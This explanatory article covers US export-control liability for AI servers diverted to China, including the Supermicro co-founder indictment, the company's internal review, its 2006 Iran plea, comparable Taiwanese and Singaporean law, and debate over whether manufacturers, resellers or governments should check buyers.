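The regulations do not specify what probability counts as "high". In the earlier invented example about red flags, a new customer whose data centre could not confirm its power supply had a 47% chance of being a front. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is high, but few would advise the seller to ship.

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the exporter did not know that it needed a licence. It only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place. The maximum penalty is the greater of about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value. Some civil charges do require knowledge, such as selling goods while knowing that a violation will follow.

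To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

According to Hughes Hubbard, BIS has also warned that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if the company broke no rule.

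### The same sale by three sellers

Suppose three American sellers each shipped 20 H100 servers to Malaysia in 2024, at the $282,000 that EarthMade paid, and all 60 ended up in China. The most that BIS could charge each seller for the transaction is

$$2 \times 20 \times \$282{,}000 = \$11.28 \text{ million}$$

The sellers differ in what they knew:

| Seller | Did it "know"? | Civil penalty | Criminal conviction |
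|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a red flag | Probably, if someone noticed the flag | Likely | Possible, if it knew the sale was unlawful |
| Deceived by forged papers | No | Possible in law, but hard to justify | No |
| Its own staff took part | Yes, through its staff | Likely | Possible for the staff and the company |

The first seller's customer refused to name its data centre. If a salesperson overlooked the blank line on the form, the seller was careless, and BIS could penalise it but prosecutors could not charge it with a crime. An email advising a colleague not to ask would give prosecutors evidence of wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Prosecutors can use wilful blindness to prove that the seller knew the destination, but they must also show that it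 knew the sale was illegal.

The second seller called the landlord, and a dishonest employee of the landlord confirmed the lease. The seller's liability depends on which shipment broke the law. If a Malaysian company took delivery and later decided to sell the servers to China, that company made the unlawful re-export. If Malaysia was only a stop on the way, US rules treat the original shipment as an export to China, and the seller was the exporter. BIS could then penalise the seller without proving intent, or close the case with a warning letter. The seller's best protection is a record of the checks it made, with dates and the names of the people it spoke to.

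At the third seller, a sales manager coached the buyer through the review. US companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, if the employees meant at least partly to benefit the company. Bringing in revenue usually counts as a benefit. A company rule against the conduct is not a complete defence. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction even though the employee had disobeyed the company's instructions. Prosecutors can still decline to charge the company. They consider its compliance programme, its past offences and how much it helped the investigation, so the outcome may depend more on their judgement than on the legal test.

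### Penalties on companies

The largest recent penalties for sending chip technology to China were imposed on companies that don't sell AI servers. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million in chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Gerut. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design tools, pleaded guilty in 2025 after employees transferred technology to a Chinese university. It agreed to pay BIS $95 million, as well as fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department.

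Gerut put the total of such penalties and forfeitures at nearly $420 million for the year to May 2026, with Applied Materials accounting for 60%. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) claims an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. This can hardly refer to the total, because the disk-drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, far more than Gerut's total.

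According to the same statement, there have been 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Most defendants in the server cases are individuals, but Hao Global, a small Texas company in the Operation Gatekeeper case, pleaded guilty along with its owner in October 2025.

The maximum civil penalty would far exceed a manufacturer's profit. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. At Supermicro's gross margins of 6.3% and 17.5%, those sales would yield gross profits of $32 million and $89 million. The maximum penalty, twice the value of the servers, would be $1.02 billion. If BIS always imposed the maximum, a 3% to 9% chance of a penalty would wipe out the expected profit. BIS rarely imposes the maximum, but a large manufacturer could still lose much more than it would gain.

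A small reseller cannot pay a fine many times its assets, and its owner may be willing to close the company and start another. The threat of prison for the owner therefore probably matters more than the size of the fine.

### Supermicro's defence

US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two others in March 2026, but did not charge the company. Five days later, in a letter from its chief executive, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim of "elaborate schemes" that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team. According to the National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026), this position in effect depends on the company having known nothing and having reasonably believed that its compliance programme worked.

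The charges partly support that account, since they allege that people hid the truth from compliance staff who had stopped shipments. But Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, so if he is guilty, Supermicro will struggle to argue that his knowledge was not its own. Brian Burke, a litigator quoted in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, said founders, senior managers and directors embody the "heart and mind of a company". Supermicro could be legally responsible for what Liaw did even if he deceived it.

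The independent directors' review looked at the transactions in the indictment and at sales to a selection of other customers for restricted products. Its findings, as Supermicro published them in August, are narrower than they may sound:

- No "current" member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. Liaw had already left, so the finding doesn't cover him.
- The company did not "directly" sell controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. In the alleged scheme, it sold to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the end user, so this could be true even if every allegation is correct.
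- The potential diversion gave no reason to distrust the company's past financial statements. This matters to investors but has little bearing on export control.

The review also concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith with management's support. This is hard to assess because Supermicro published neither the evidence nor the list of other customers. Mark Newman, a Bernstein analyst, summed up Supermicro's message as "nothing to see here". The company's announcement mentions continuing government investigations but, as Gerut noted in August, leaves out the arrests in Taiwan and a grand jury subpoena.

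The 2024 review is a reason for caution because it missed the alleged scheme. It examined exports mainly because of concerns about Russia, though it found weaknesses in documentation, tracking and training. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) lists the review's recommendations, which included appointing a new chief financial officer and a chief compliance officer. Supermicro did not give the compliance job to someone other than its finance chief until March 2026, about 15 months later. David Weigand was still chief financial officer in August.

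This time the board adopted all the recommendations, but the company has not published them. DeAnna Luna, the acting chief compliance officer, reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive, Charles Liang. A dispute over a large order could therefore still reach Liang before the independent directors hear of it.

### The subpoenas

Supermicro has disclosed several demands for documents. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, subpoenaed the company in late 2024 after a short seller (an investor betting that the share price will fall) published a critical report, according to *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a company filing. The SEC sent another subpoena on 28 April 2026. Its staff have asked for documents about customers, including the one in the indictment. The grand jury subpoena came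 from the Manhattan prosecutors handling Liaw's case.

Investigators use subpoenas to demand evidence, including from companies they do not suspect. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors sought Nvidia's records on Supermicro and Megaspeed but regarded Nvidia as a witness.

In November, Manhattan prosecutors were also examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had helped to smuggle Supermicro products to China, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never a customer, but Megaspeed could still have bought the servers from a reseller. On 1 December, Supermicro added that Megaspeed had never been an end user either, which is harder for a manufacturer to verify.

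*Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had received only "limited cooperation" from Supermicro, while the company said it had volunteered information and engaged with every request. Both statements could be accurate, since a company can respond to every request without providing everything requested.

### The Iran case of 2006

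Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to a smaller offence of the same kind, illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. Between September 2001 and March 2003, it had made six shipments of servers, motherboards and chassis through a distributor in Dubai. None of the three founders faced charges.

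Criminal and civil penalties can apply to the same sales, as they did in this case. Supermicro paid a $150,000 criminal fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. BIS brought 12 charges. Three were for selling goods with knowledge that a violation would occur, and three were for false statements on export declarations. The other six were presumably for the shipments themselves, and those charges would not have required proof of intent. Officials said that the senior director of strategic sales "knew of, or had reason to know" about the embargo, so a sales executive's knowledge counted against the company.

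The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". The three payments total $454,727, less than the difference between the Chinese and US prices of a single B300 server in April 2026.

Prosecutors deciding whether to charge Supermicro can consider the earlier conviction, but it is 20 years old and the company cooperated at the time. Whether they trust the directors' review probably matters more. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that the worst outcome for Supermicro would be an investigation that the Justice Department did not trust.

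Customers and investors can act before that decision. Supermicro's shares fell by a third the day after the court unsealed the indictment, and shareholders sued. ServerNews' *Скандал с контрабандными ИИ-серверами Supermicro не повлиял на её взаимоотношения* repeats a research firm's claim that Oracle cancelled an order for 300 to 400 full-rack systems, worth $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, but neither company confirmed it. If the claim is true, Supermicro lost more revenue from that order than it allegedly earned from the servers diverted that spring.

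### The same trade under other laws

A company that knowingly joined such a scheme could face charges in the United States and be out of reach elsewhere, because the offences protect different parties:

| Place | Main charges in the server cases | Whom the offence protects | Could a supplier that joined the scheme face the same charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Conspiracy to break export controls and to smuggle | The government | Yes |
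| Taiwan | Breach of trust and forgery | The employer, for breach of trust | Not for breach of trust, because it cannot betray itself |
| Singapore | Fraud | The supplier | No, because nobody would have deceived it |

Taiwan's prosecutors had to show harm to Nvidia and Supermicro because, as CNA reported in August, illegally exporting these servers to China was not in itself a crime there. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster PTS, explains that Taiwan's control list names China as a restricted destination only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, which do not include chips.

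Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 12 October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to the list, which would make sending restricted ones to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The ban was not yet in force on 2 November, when the legislature held a hearing on amending the Act, because the ministry was still working out the details.

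Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors are already seeking that much for four of the Flying Tiger defendants, so the change might not lengthen sentences much. It would mainly let prosecutors bring cases without showing that an employer was the victim, and charge a reseller who had no help from inside the supplier. It should not affect the Flying Tiger defendants, because new criminal offences do not normally apply to past conduct.

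Prosecutors in Singapore can prove the fraud charges without showing that the servers reached China, but they must show that someone lied. Their case would be much weaker if a buyer told the supplier the truth and the supplier sold anyway.

### Who should do the checking

Nvidia assigns much of the responsibility to the companies that build and sell its servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quotes Nvidia as saying that it sells mainly to well-known partners, including server manufacturers, "who help us ensure that all sales comply" with export rules. In May, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang likewise called on Supermicro to improve its checks. Supermicro, however, wants the whole industry to share the task.

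There is a good case for placing most of the duty on manufacturers, at least for large orders. They have the serial numbers and order history, can refuse to ship, and can afford to hire an auditor or pay a fine. The main objection is that they often never meet the buyer. They also need safeguards against their own staff, since prosecutors allege that employees helped the buyer in both the Taiwanese and Company-1 cases.

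The knowledge standard complicates this, because a company that asks more questions can be held responsible for more. ServerNews, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, reports that Nvidia now requires partners to name their customers before ordering and to keep traceable records through assembly and shipping. If a partner's list includes a suspicious name, Nvidia can no longer say that only the manufacturer knew. The ban on self-blinding is meant to stop companies from deliberately avoiding the facts, but a company that does so is hard to distinguish from one that never set up a way to collect them. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by counting a foreign data centre's failure to answer against the seller.

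The same ambiguity affects Nvidia's defence. In remarks for lawmakers on 1 December, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The legal test is wider, because it also covers a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion but has not concluded that it is happening. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Huang that he had shown "wilful blindness" towards national security concerns. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had said the week before that he had no reason to call the company anything but "a good corporate citizen".

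Resellers are closer to the buyer and can often visit the site cheaply. They should be held responsible for what they tell the manufacturer, but making them primarily responsible would leave the most important check to the companies with the least money and, in several cases, to the people accused of smuggling.

Unlike sellers, governments can demand bank records, compare what several manufacturers sold to the same buyer, and send people to prison. BIS has lacked the staff to do this often. Congress gave it an extra $44 million, with provision for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce, according to Gerut. The request covers export controls on every kind of product, but it is less than the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025.

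More staff will not produce quick results, because most investigations take years, according to Rybicki. Sellers can refuse an order the same day, so governments cannot replace sellers' checks. Officials are better placed to test whether those checks work. For example, they could visit a random sample of approved buyers and penalise sellers that approved an obvious front company.

Courts may also widen the duty through private lawsuits. Ukrainian citizens are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas over injuries from Russian weapons that contained American components. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case and argue that they did not make the sales. The judge was due to hear arguments in May 2026. The case concerns cheap, widely sold components, which are far harder to trace than AI servers. If the plaintiffs won anyway, a server manufacturer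 would find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended with the first buyer.
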